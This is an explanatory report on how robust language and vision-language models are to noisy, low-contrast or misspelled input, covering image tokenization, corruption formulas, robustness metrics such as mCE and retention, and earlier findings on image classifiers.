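# How robustness to noisy or low-contrast input varies across model sizes and release generations

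## Degraded input, and how models take in images and text

In machine learning, robustness means how well a model maintains its accuracy when its input gets worse. This report covers language models, which take text and answer in text, and vision-language models, which also take images. Developers mostly compare these models on clean text and clear pictures, but people also use them on messier input. For example, someone might photograph a shop receipt that has faded to pale grey, under a weak kitchen lamp, and ask a model for the total. The questions are whether this year's model would get the total right more often than last year's, and whether a developer's most expensive model would do better than its cheapest.

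*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tested 18 systems on 812 samples of text-bearing images, including receipts, and found that systems with higher clean accuracy (the share of correct answers on undamaged images) were not necessarily more robust. This gives some reason to doubt that larger and newer models are more robust. The way a model takes in an image helps explain how accuracy and robustness can differ.

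Degraded input is an image or text whose content is unchanged but harder to read because of noise, low contrast, blur, compression or typing errors. A corruption is a specified way of degrading input at a stated severity, so that two laboratories can degrade the same image in the same way.

### From photograph to vectors

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. Software first shrinks the picture if it exceeds the model's size limit, then cuts it into square patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels on a side. The vision encoder, a neural network, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). It also mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch that holds the left half of an "8" can depend on the patch that holds the right half. Most designs then merge neighbouring vectors to save computation. A projection layer, which is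 a small network or a single matrix, converts the resulting vectors to the length that the language model uses. The language model handles each converted vector as one visual token, in the same sequence as the words of the question.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes each step of how Google's open model Gemma 3 takes in an image. The model divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 vectors. It then averages neighbouring vectors to reduce the grid to 16 × 16, and passes the resulting 256 visual tokens through a linear projection into the language model.

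Other developers merge less. In the Qwen-VL line from Alibaba, a small network compresses each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one token, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the resulting token counts for an image of the same size as Gemma's:

| Model | Patch side | Pixels behind one visual token | Tokens for an 896 × 896 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 14 | 56 × 56 | 256 |
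| Qwen2.5-VL | 14 | 28 × 28 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-VL | 16 | 32 × 32 | 784 |

If a digit on the receipt is 20 pixels tall and 12 wide, one Gemma 3 token has to represent about eight digits. Qwen3-VL, the newer Qwen model, uses fewer tokens for the picture than its predecessor, so a newer model does not necessarily divide an image more finely. Using fewer tokens need not make it worse, because a token can hold more or less information, and Qwen3-VL passes output from several layers of the encoder to the language model.

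### What resizing does to small print

The Gemma example uses a fixed input size. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that works at the image's own resolution, so larger images produce more tokens. Baidu's *Qianfan-VL* (2025) instead uses tiling. It cuts a large image into as many as 12 tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and adds one shrunken copy of the whole image, so that the model gets the layout as well as the detail.

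Commercial services set their own limits on image size, and these differ considerably between releases. Suppose the receipt photo measures 3,000 × 4,000 pixels and its digits are 24 pixels tall. Under OpenAI's published rules, GPT-4o's standard handling first fits the photo inside a 2,048-pixel square, then reduces the shorter side to 768 pixels. This produces a 768 × 1,024 image with digits about 6 pixels tall. GPT-6 Astra, on its default setting, keeps the photo at full size and the digits at 24 pixels, because the photo needs 11,750 patches and the limit is 30,000.

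Claude models show a milder version of this. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, models from Claude 4.7 onward receive a 3,840 × 2,160 pixel image at 2,576 × 1,449, and earlier models receive it at 1,456 × 819. The guide warns that resizing may make text less legible.

Some of a new release's apparent improvement at reading images may come from a higher limit on image size. On the automatic setting, GPT-5.4 shrinks an image to at most 2,500 patches and GPT-5.5 allows 10,000, though GPT-5.4 also accepts the larger budget if the user requests it. Google's *Media resolution* page describes a similar setting for Gemini, with up to 1,120 tokens per image at the level Google recommends for most image analysis. A tester who keeps the default settings is therefore comparing differences in those settings as well as differences between models.

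### How text becomes tokens

Text goes through fewer steps. A program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed list, and each piece has a number that the model uses to look up a vector. Developers usually build the list before training the model, often by a method called byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds that pair to the list as a new piece, and repeats this many thousands of times. As a result, common words become single pieces, while rare strings remain split into several.

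A typing error can change how a word is split into tokens. If the token list contains "receipt", "rec", "ie" and "pt", the correctly spelled word becomes one token, while the misspelling "reciept" becomes three, none of which is the token that represented "receipt" in the training text. The two spellings look nearly alike to a human reader, but the language model starts from different vectors. It can still recover the meaning from the surrounding words, or because misspellings were common in its training text. Damage to images usually has a more gradual effect, because a slight change in a few pixels shifts a patch's vector somewhat without changing the number of tokens.

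A model takes in the word "TOTAL" printed on a receipt as image patches, without using the tokenizer that processes typed text. Its tolerance for typing errors is therefore weak evidence that it will tolerate faded print.

### Noise

Image noise is random variation in pixel values that is unrelated to the scene. Most tests of it go back to ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions, three of them noise, at five severities each. *ConwayNet* (2026) gives the formulas for the three noise corruptions, where x is a colour value from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright) and c sets the severity.

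Gaussian noise changes every value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation c, then clips the result to the range 0 to 1. Hendrycks and Dietterich associate it with low light. At c = 0.08, the mildest setting in *ConwayNet*, most values in a patch of paper whose true value is 0.80 come out between 0.72 and 0.88.

Shot noise exists because light arrives in separate photons. The formula draws a whole number k from a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) with mean c × x, and sets the pixel to k/c. The result has a standard deviation of √(x/c). At c = 60, paper with a value of 0.80 gets noise of about 0.115, which is 14% of its value. With a quarter of the light, the same paper has a value of 0.20 and the noise halves to 0.058, but this is 29% of the value, twice the earlier proportion.

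Salt-and-pepper noise replaces a fraction c of the values, half with 0 and half with 1. The colour version, in which each channel of a pixel can flip separately, is called impulse noise and can result from bit errors.

Shrinking an image can also reduce its noise. Reducing the receipt photo to GPT-4o's size merges about 15 pixels into one. If the software takes plain averages and the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, Gaussian noise of 0.08 falls to about 0.02, while a pen stroke two pixels wide loses only about half its difference from the paper. But strokes that are close together may merge, and no later step can separate them. Whether shrinking a noisy photo helps or hurts therefore depends on the size of the print.

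### Contrast, and why it is not brightness

Contrast is the difference in light between a thing and its surroundings, relative to the overall light level. One common formula is the Michelson contrast, (Lmax − Lmin)/(Lmax + Lmin), where Lmax and Lmin are the highest and lowest luminance in the picture. If the receipt's paper has a luminance of 80 and its faded ink 60, the Michelson contrast is 20/140, or 0.14. With fresh ink at 5, it would be 75/85, or 0.88.

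The other common formula is root-mean-square (RMS) contrast, the standard deviation of all pixel values divided by their mean. If ink covers a tenth of the faded receipt, the mean is 78, the standard deviation is 6, and the RMS contrast is 0.077.

These numbers can differ widely for the same image. Meese, Baker and Summers (2017) point out in *Perception of global image contrast involves transparent spatial filtering* that the Michelson value depends on only two locations. When they pasted one small high-contrast patch into a pale picture, its Michelson contrast rose from 29% to 100%, while its RMS contrast rose only from 8% to 10%. A dark table edge and a spot of glare would have the same effect on the receipt photo, but the print would be as faint as before. The Michelson value also barely distinguishes ordinary photographs from one another. In *Low-Level Contrast Statistics of Natural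 Images*, it averaged 99%, while RMS contrast ranged from 0.12 to 1.62.

Some researchers calculate RMS contrast without dividing by the mean, reporting only the standard deviation of pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale. That version can never exceed 0.5, so a figure of 1.62 is impossible under it. In *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure in natural environments*, Tabandeh and Spitschan (2026) report RMS contrasts from 0.001 to 0.365 across 671 measurements of indoor and outdoor scenes. Readers need to know which formula was used before comparing those values with other studies. RMS also doesn't measure perceived contrast. When Meese and colleagues had observers match patterns for overall contrast, RMS did not predict the matches.

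Low contrast is a separate fault from low brightness. Dimming the kitchen lamp to a quarter of its brightness lowers the paper from 80 to 20 and the ink from 60 to 15, but the Michelson contrast (now 5/35) stays at 0.14 and the RMS contrast at 0.077. Without division by mean brightness, the RMS contrast falls from 0.06 to 0.015, because it then depends on brightness too. If the lamp is restored and stray light adds 60 to everything, the picture is brighter than at the start, but its Michelson contrast is nearly halved, to 20/260. ImageNet-C accordingly has separate brightness and contrast corruptions.

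Dim light still does harm because it increases noise relative to contrast. On the 0-to-1 scale, with the shot noise described above, the gap between the receipt's paper and ink at full light is 0.20 and the noise on the paper is 0.115, so the gap is 1.7 times the noise. At quarter light, the gap is 0.05 and the noise is 0.058, so the gap is 0.9 times the noise. A receipt that is both faint and badly lit has two separate problems, and a test that varies only one of them is little guide to the effect of the other. The later section on contrast thresholds covers how faint a pattern can get before a model misses it.

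### Accidents and attacks

All of this damage is unintentional. Much of the research on robustness instead studies adversarial examples, which are images with small changes computed to make a particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of corruptions that are not tailored to the model, and adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy that an opponent can force with a change below some fixed size.

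The subject here is the first kind, natural damage. The two kinds differ in how the damage came about, though the resulting images can look the same. Natural damage includes noise that a researcher adds by formula, as long as the formula does not depend on the model under test. A model can do well on average and still do badly in the worst case, so results about faded receipts do not carry over to security.

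### Size, generation and tier

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network runs for each token, so they have both a total and an active parameter count. The largest Qwen3-VL has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active ones. Neither count indicates much about the vision encoder, the part that handles pixels. Qianfan-VL comes in versions of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and all three have a vision encoder of 300 million.

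Each new release in a developer's line of models is a generation, and different generations change different parts of the model or its training. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), Qwen2-VL replaced Qwen-VL's fixed input size with one that varies with the image. Later releases kept the variable input size and changed the encoder and the training.

A tier is a model's place in its developer's price list at one time, such as flagship or mini. Anthropic estimates that processing a thousand images of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels costs about $1.30 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $5.18 with Claude Opus 5.5. These two models differ in tier, generation, and the size limit for large photos.

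The effects of size and release generation are often hard to separate because a new flagship is often both larger and more expensive than the model it replaces. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Its replacement, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), has 1.05 trillion, with 52 billion active. Mistral AI earlier listed Mistral Large at $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens; the new model costs 40% more, at $0.70 and $2.10. If Large 4 gets the receipt's total right and Large 3 gets it wrong, the cause could be the extra parameters, a better encoder or eleven months of improvements in training, and we can't tell which from these two models alone. Comparisons between models of different sizes from the same release come closer to isolating the effect of size. Mistral AI released three small models alongside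 Large 3, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025).

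## How robustness is scored

Common measures of robustness can rank the same two models differently on how well they cope with degraded images. In an invented example, model A answers 90% of a set of questions correctly with clean images, 72% with degraded images, and 40% with only the text of the questions. Model B scores 80%, 68% and 40%. Some measures also need a reference model, a third system that stays the same in every comparison. Here it gets 20% of the questions wrong with clean images and 40% wrong with degraded ones.

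| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on degraded images | share of correct answers | 72% | 68% | A |
| Drop | clean accuracy − degraded accuracy | 18 points | 12 points | B |
| Retention | degraded accuracy ÷ clean accuracy | 80% | 85% | B |
| Corruption error | error ÷ reference model's error, both on degraded images | 28/40 = 70% | 32/40 = 80% | A |
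| Relative version of corruption error | drop ÷ reference model's drop | 18/20 = 90% | 12/20 = 60% | B |
| Relative corruption error (RCE) | drop ÷ (clean accuracy − accuracy without the image) | 18/50 = 36% | 12/40 = 30% | B |

Model A comes out ahead on two measures and Model B on four, though every figure comes from the same test.

### Accuracy, drop and retention

Accuracy on degraded images is the most direct measure. A tester applies a corruption at a stated severity to every image and calculates the share of correct answers. This is usually the right figure for choosing a model to read receipts much like the test images, and Model A leads on it by 4 percentage points. But it doesn't isolate robustness, because a model can score well on degraded images just by being good at the task. Model A led by 10 points on clean images, and the corruption cut that lead to 4. If the real receipts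 are in worse shape than the test images, Model B may well be the better choice.

The drop measures how much accuracy a model loses because of the damage. This helps when deciding, for example, whether to buy a better scanner, which could gain Model A up to 18 points and Model B up to 12. Ranking models by their drop favours weak ones, because a model that gets 10% right on clean images can't lose more than 10 points.

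Retention adjusts for a model's clean accuracy, but a weak model can still score well on it. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* averages retention over five corruptions at three severities each. On its charts, tables and geometry diagrams, the highest retention was 98%, achieved by a pipeline in which one program extracts the text from the image and GPT-5.1 answers from that text alone. The pipeline's clean accuracy was only 26%. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had 89% retention and 78% clean accuracy, so it still answered about 70% of the questions correctly on degraded images, compared with about 26% for the pipeline.

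That study also caps retention at 100% in each condition before averaging, so a gain under one corruption can't cancel a loss under another. As a result, a model with 80% clean accuracy that scores 84% in one condition and 76% in another has a capped retention of 97.5%, even though its average accuracy across the two is still 80%.

A small drop in accuracy can hide a larger number of changed answers. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), which tests vision-language models on 49 kinds of image change, expresses the drop as harmful flips (answers that go from right to wrong) minus helpful flips (from wrong to right). On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, low-severity corruptions caused harmful flips on 1.8% of questions and helpful flips on 1.1%. Accuracy fell by only about 0.7 percentage points, though nearly 3% of answers switched between right and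 wrong.

A model can also keep its answer but give it a lower probability, which no accuracy-based measure detects. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked the probabilities that 13 models gave to each answer option. It found that mild corruption could raise accuracy while making those probabilities a worse guide to whether the answer was right.

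### Corruption error and the reference model

Some corruptions are harder than others for every model. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a model's error by a reference model's error on the same corruption. With E for the model's error rate at each of five severities, and R for the reference model's:

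Corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅)

Mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this figure over all the corruption types in a benchmark such as ImageNet-C. Lower is better, and 100% means the model does as badly as the reference.

Hendrycks and Dietterich use AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the reference, and write that any baseline will do. The choice can change how models rank on an average over several corruptions, though not on a single corruption, where every model's error is divided by the same number. In an average, a corruption on which the reference model makes few errors counts for more. Suppose one model has an error of 10% on noise and 40% on blur, and another has 20% and 25%. If the reference has errors of 20% and 80%, the first model has a mean corruption error (mCE) of 50% and the second 66%. If the reference makes equally many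 errors on noise and blur, the second model has the lower mCE.

Published mCE figures are comparable only when they share a reference model and a test set. Saxena and colleagues use the model with the lowest clean accuracy as their reference, which is Gemma-3-12B on MMBench and Molmo2-8B on MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions from academic subjects. An mCE of 80% on either set can't be compared with an mCE of 80% measured against AlexNet.

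Like plain accuracy, mCE rewards general ability. A classifier that hardly degrades at all can have a worse mCE than one whose errors jump, if the second made few errors to begin with. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error from each term before dividing:

Relative corruption error for one corruption = [(E₁ − E_clean) + … + (E₅ − E_clean)] / [(R₁ − R_clean) + … + (R₅ − R_clean)]

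Relative mCE is the average of this ratio over the corruption types. The numerator is the drop in accuracy, summed over the severities, so relative mCE also favours models with low clean accuracy, which have less accuracy to lose. It becomes erratic when a corruption barely affects the reference model. If a change in brightness raises the reference model's error by one point and another model's by three, the second model scores 300% for brightness, which may add more to its average than several corruptions that did far more damage.

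### Testing without the image

A model that ignores the image loses no accuracy when the image gets worse. A hypothetical Model C that uses only the wording of the questions and gets 40% of them right would have a drop of 0 and a retention of 100%, both perfect scores. To detect this, a tester needs a no-image baseline, which is the model's accuracy on the same questions with the images removed.

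The no-image baseline is often well above random guessing. MMMU-Pro offers ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%, but Qwen3-VL-4B scored about 24% without the images and 31.5% with them. Models can also answer some questions that have neither an image nor answer options. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* reports that GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of its questions correctly from the text alone. Some were mathematics problems whose text already contained every number. In another case, the model could infer "Malaysia" from "RM", the abbreviation for the country's currency. The researchers treated correct answers they could not explain this way as possible signs that the model had seen the material in training.

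Saxena and colleagues subtract the no-image baseline from clean accuracy to get the visual gain, the number of points that the image contributes. It is 50 for Model A, 40 for Model B and 0 for Model C. They then divide the drop by the visual gain:

RCE = drop / visual gain × 100%

At an RCE of 100%, the degraded image is no more useful than no image, and above 100% the model would do better without it. RCE is the right measure of how much of the image's contribution the damage destroys. The similarly named relative corruption error in ImageNet-C instead divides a model's drop in accuracy by a reference model's drop.

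RCE is undefined for Model C because it is zero divided by zero. For a model with a small visual gain, RCE is defined but unstable. Qwen3-VL-4B's visual gain on MMMU-Pro was 7.1 points, and its two most harmful corruptions each lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points, an RCE of 104%. Its mean RCE over all 133 combinations of corruption and severity was −6.8%, so its accuracy was on average slightly higher with the altered images than with the clean ones. Saxena and colleagues read this as a sign that the model makes little use of the images. However, 6.8% of 7.1 points is only about half a point, or two or three questions out of 532.

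RCE also depends on how a model behaves when the image is missing, which is separate from how well it reads a degraded image. If Model B declined to answer half of the questions it now gets right without the image, its baseline would fall to 20%, its visual gain would rise to 60 points, and its RCE would improve from 30% to 20%. If it scored 50% without the image, its RCE would be 40% and Model A would have the better score.

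### Worst cases and combined scores

An average over several corruptions can conceal one that makes a model nearly useless. The accuracies of 72% and 68% in the example could be averages of these results:

| | Noise | Low contrast | Compression | Blur | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84% | 84% | 84% | 36% | 72% |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 68% | 64% | 68% |

The worst-case drop is the largest drop in accuracy across all test settings. For Model A it is 54 points, on blur, and for Model B it is 16. Saxena and colleagues define the severe-failure rate as the share of test settings in which the drop exceeds a tenth of the model's clean accuracy. That limit is 9 points for Model A, which exceeds it only on blur, one of the four corruptions, so its rate is 25%. Model B exceeds its limit of 8 points on all four, so its rate is 100%. Someone who can't predict what will go wrong with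 the photos and must avoid a very large drop has reason to prefer Model B, but Model A is clearly better if the photos are never blurred.

Both measures depend on which corruptions the tester includes. Adding corruptions can raise the worst-case drop but not lower it, while adding harmless ones lowers the severe-failure rate. The severe-failure rate also makes models look less robust on hard benchmarks. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Gemma-3-12B's largest drop was 32 points on MMBench and 10 on MMMU-Pro, but its severe-failure rate was 8% on MMBench and 27% on MMMU-Pro. Its clean accuracy on MMMU-Pro was only 33%, so a drop of little more than 3 points counted as severe.

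*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* scores robustness as the cube root of clean accuracy × average retention × worst-case retention, where worst-case retention is the lowest accuracy under any condition divided by clean accuracy. With the results above, Model A scores the cube root of 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.40, or 0.66, and Model B scores 0.82. If each model's losses had been spread evenly across the four corruptions, the scores would have been 0.832 and 0.833. These nearly equal scores would not show that Model A gives more correct answers while Model B loses fewer to corruption.

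Averages also depend on how many similar corruptions a benchmark contains. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes two corruptions as overlapping when networks robust to one tend to be robust to the other. ImageNet-C includes three kinds of noise and four of blur. To the extent that the kinds of noise overlap, the average counts a model's weakness on noise three times.

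Some benchmarks don't test the kinds of image damage that a given reader cares about. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* began with 18 candidate corruptions and kept glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, colour shift and snow, partly because they separated the models well. It dropped noise and low contrast, so its retention scores are only indirect evidence about faded or grainy receipts.

### Severity levels

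Testers apply each corruption at several strengths, because slight noise may have no effect and heavy noise ruins any image. *VLM-RobustBench* uses low, mid and high levels. Its Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.06 or 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale, and its contrast corruption uses factors of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, where a lower factor means less contrast.

These severity labels are not comparable across benchmarks. The high setting for Gaussian noise in *VLM-RobustBench* is 0.10, barely above 0.08, the mildest setting in ImageNet-C. A model reported to withstand high noise on one benchmark may have been tested at about the mildest level of another.

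Different corruptions at the same level can also vary in difficulty, even when a tester matches them by appearance. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* matched 18 corruptions this way in a pilot study with 100 questions and six models. At each of four levels, the researchers adjusted every corruption until the image differed from the original by a fixed amount on LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network's features to approximate how different two images look to people. On average, the models lost 46% of their clean accuracy with pixelation, 12% with Gaussian noise, 4% with reduced contrast and 2% with frost. Pixelation merges neighbouring pixels into blocks and makes letters unrecognisable, while a uniform loss of contrast leaves their shapes intact.

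Saxena and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the Qwen3-VL models. On MMBench, glass blur at the low setting, which jumbles nearby pixels slightly, lowered scores by an average of 7.0 points, while JPEG compression at the high setting lowered them by 0.3. The conference version of *VLM-RobustBench*, which covers 15 models including GPT-5.4-mini, likewise concludes that how distorted an image looks to a person does not reliably predict how much the distortion lowers a model's score.

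A stronger level of the same corruption isn't always more harmful, either. As glass blur went from low to high, the Qwen3-VL models' drop shrank from 7.0 points to 4.1, possibly because heavier blurring smooths over the jumbled pixels. Saxena and colleagues found that a milder level did more harm than a stronger one in 30% of all combinations of model and corruption on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro.

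They argue that these reversals reflect real behaviour because fixed random seeds make every run repeatable, but the results still depend on which questions happen to be in the test. Most drops at the low setting on MMMU-Pro were a point or less, and one point is about five questions, so some of the reversals are probably chance. The glass blur result is less likely to be chance, because the same decline appeared in the InternVL3.5 models.

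### Typing-error rates

For text, the typing-error rate measures severity. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the number of typing errors divided by the number of words, and tests rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. At 10%, a 20-word question contains two errors. The paper's program picks words at random, favouring long ones, and replaces, inserts, deletes or swaps characters according to the language's keyboard layout. It leaves numbers alone, whether in digits or words. An error that turned "$50" into "$60" would change the question instead of making it harder to read.

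Comparing error rates across studies requires checking the unit first. An error rate of 10% per character would mean one error for every two five-letter words, or 50% on Zhao and colleagues' per-word scale. Even at the same rate, their models did better with errors based on keyboard layout than with errors that ignored it, possibly because the training text contained many ordinary typing mistakes.

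As with images, the same severity of noise lowers scores more on some tasks than on others. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen models at a 10% error rate. The models' scores stayed about the same on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from just over 50% to around 45% on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test.

How robust the models appear also depends on the measure. A fall from 50% to 45% is a drop of 5 points and a retention of 90%. Belebele has four options per question, so guessing alone would give 25%, and the models kept 20 of the 25 points they had scored above that level, or 80%. Guessing helps even more on the sentence task, which has only three possible answers, so part of the apparent robustness there may arise because scores have less room to fall before they reach chance.

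## What image classifiers showed before vision-language models

Before vision-language models came into wide use, researchers used image classifiers to study whether better models cope better with degraded images. An image classifier is a network that assigns a whole picture to one category from a fixed list. The usual test was ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories such as "toucan" and "pelican". Classifiers improved quickly on ImageNet after AlexNet in 2012, but researchers did not know how much of that improvement carried over to images with noise, blur or fog.

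### ImageNet-C, 2018–2019

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, July 2018) released the first version of ImageNet-C. The paper already contained their main finding, that the harm done by corruption had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, a 2015 design. The March 2019 paper replaced this version.

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five levels of severity. They include noise, blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a classifier handles corruptions absent from its training data.

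The table gives some of Hendrycks and Dietterich's results in percent. Lower is better in every column, and a higher number in a model's name means a larger model of the same design.

| Classifier | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
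| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE (error on corrupted images) fell by almost a quarter, while relative mCE (the extra error that corruption causes) rose slightly. With Gaussian noise, for example, AlexNet misclassified 88.6% of images and ResNet-50 about 71%, averaged over the five severities, an improvement of nearly 18 points. But ResNet-50 was about 20 points better on clean images, so noise raised its error by 47 points, compared with 45 for AlexNet. ResNet-50 was clearly the better choice for classifying noisy photographs, but only because it was better at recognising objects in general.

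Low contrast caused a somewhat smaller drop for ResNet-50 (about 37 points) than for AlexNet (42 points). With JPEG compression, ResNet-50 had the larger drop, about 23 points compared with AlexNet's 17.

The DenseNet and ResNeXt designs, which combine more of a network's internal features, reduced the extra error caused by corruption. DenseNet-121 made more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones. The larger DenseNet and ResNeXt models improved on both mCE and relative mCE, whereas the larger VGG and ResNet models improved on mCE but stayed about level on relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that extra capacity and redundancy make large networks more stable, though they did not isolate the cause.

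Running a standard denoising program on images before ResNet-50 classified them raised its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the program smoothed away fine detail in images that had no noise. A program that evens out local contrast lowered mCE slightly, to 74.5%, after some retraining.

### Effective robustness, 2020–2021

Relative mCE doesn't fully separate robustness from general ability, because the drop one should expect also depends on clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with two models. One falls from 80% to 75% on a harder set of images, and the other from 90% to 76%. To judge them, a tester needs to know what ordinary models with 80% and 90% clean accuracy would score on the harder set. Effective robustness supplies that baseline in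 four steps:

1. Measure many ordinary models on both sets of images, and plot each model as a point, with clean accuracy on one axis and accuracy on the harder set (shifted accuracy) on the other.
2. Stretch both axes near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, so it should count for more than going from 50% to 51%.
3. Fit a straight line through the points. The line gives a predicted shifted accuracy for any clean accuracy.
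4. Subtract the prediction from the model's actual shifted accuracy. The remainder is its effective robustness, and a model on the line has none.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, worked out when such a line should appear. In their simplified case, the examples of two categories form two round, bell-shaped clouds, and the shift makes the clouds wider or moves them closer together. If the clouds double in width and nothing else changes, the line has a slope of one half on axes stretched with the probit function, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. That line makes these predictions:

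| Clean accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Predicted drop |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 14 points |
| 90% | 74% | 16 points |
| 99% | 88% | 11 points |

The two models in the example have effective robustness of about 9 and 2 points relative to this line. The drop predicted by the line grows and then shrinks as clean accuracy rises, even though no model on the line has any effective robustness. A new model with a smaller drop than its predecessor may therefore just be further along the same line.

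Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers, but most of their conclusions concern new photographs rather than degraded ones. One test set, ImageNetV2, contains new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's own test images. Accuracy on the original test images predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and newer architectures mostly followed the same relationship.

Extra training data lifted some models slightly above the line. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below the line. Shrinking the ordinary ImageNet training set by a factor of up to 32 lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so any benefit from extra data may come more from its variety than its quantity.

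Some specially trained models had high effective robustness on simulated corruptions, but this correlated only weakly (0.24) with how they did on ImageNetV2. A good average score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence of robustness to photographs that differ from the test set in ways nobody has simulated.

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and checked individual corruptions on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. For each corruption, they fitted a line relating accuracy on clean images to accuracy on corrupted ones. The line accounted for nearly all the variation in corrupted accuracy for fog (R² = 0.99) and brightness (0.94), but less than half for Gaussian noise (0.44), so clean accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on noisy images. With fog, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

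The researchers' explanation is that Gaussian noise varies equally in every direction, while photographs vary mostly in broad, smooth patterns and much less in fine detail, so noise swamps the fine detail first. Two classifiers with equal clean accuracy can depend on that detail to different degrees. When the researchers generated noise with the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

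These results don't fully agree with the DenseNet and ResNeXt figures, where larger models reduced the extra error as well as the total. This may be partly because the ImageNet-C averages include noise, for which the linear fit is weakest. But Miller and colleagues also found that the fit was closer for every corruption on ImageNet-C than on the CIFAR-10 version, and they did not explain why.

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can also disappear. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features (parts of the input irrelevant to the answer) can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher clean accuracy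 do worse on shifted data.

### Classifiers against people, 2021

Hendrycks and Dietterich called classifiers "decidedly subhuman" on corrupted images but reported no tests of people. For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues showed altered pictures to 90 people in a darkened room, for 200 milliseconds each, and asked them to choose among 16 categories such as chair, dog and airplane. They gave the same pictures to 52 models. The 17 sets of pictures included ones with uniform noise (random values spread evenly over a range), reduced contrast and blur.

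The best models beat people on 12 of the 17 sets, including uniform noise and low contrast. People did better on blurred images, sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

Only four people took the low-contrast test, and they might have done better with more than a glance at each picture. The benchmark scores also leave out pictures at 3% and 1% of their original contrast, because people got fewer than 20% of those right (guessing would give about 6%). The scores therefore don't show which models cope best with the faintest pictures.

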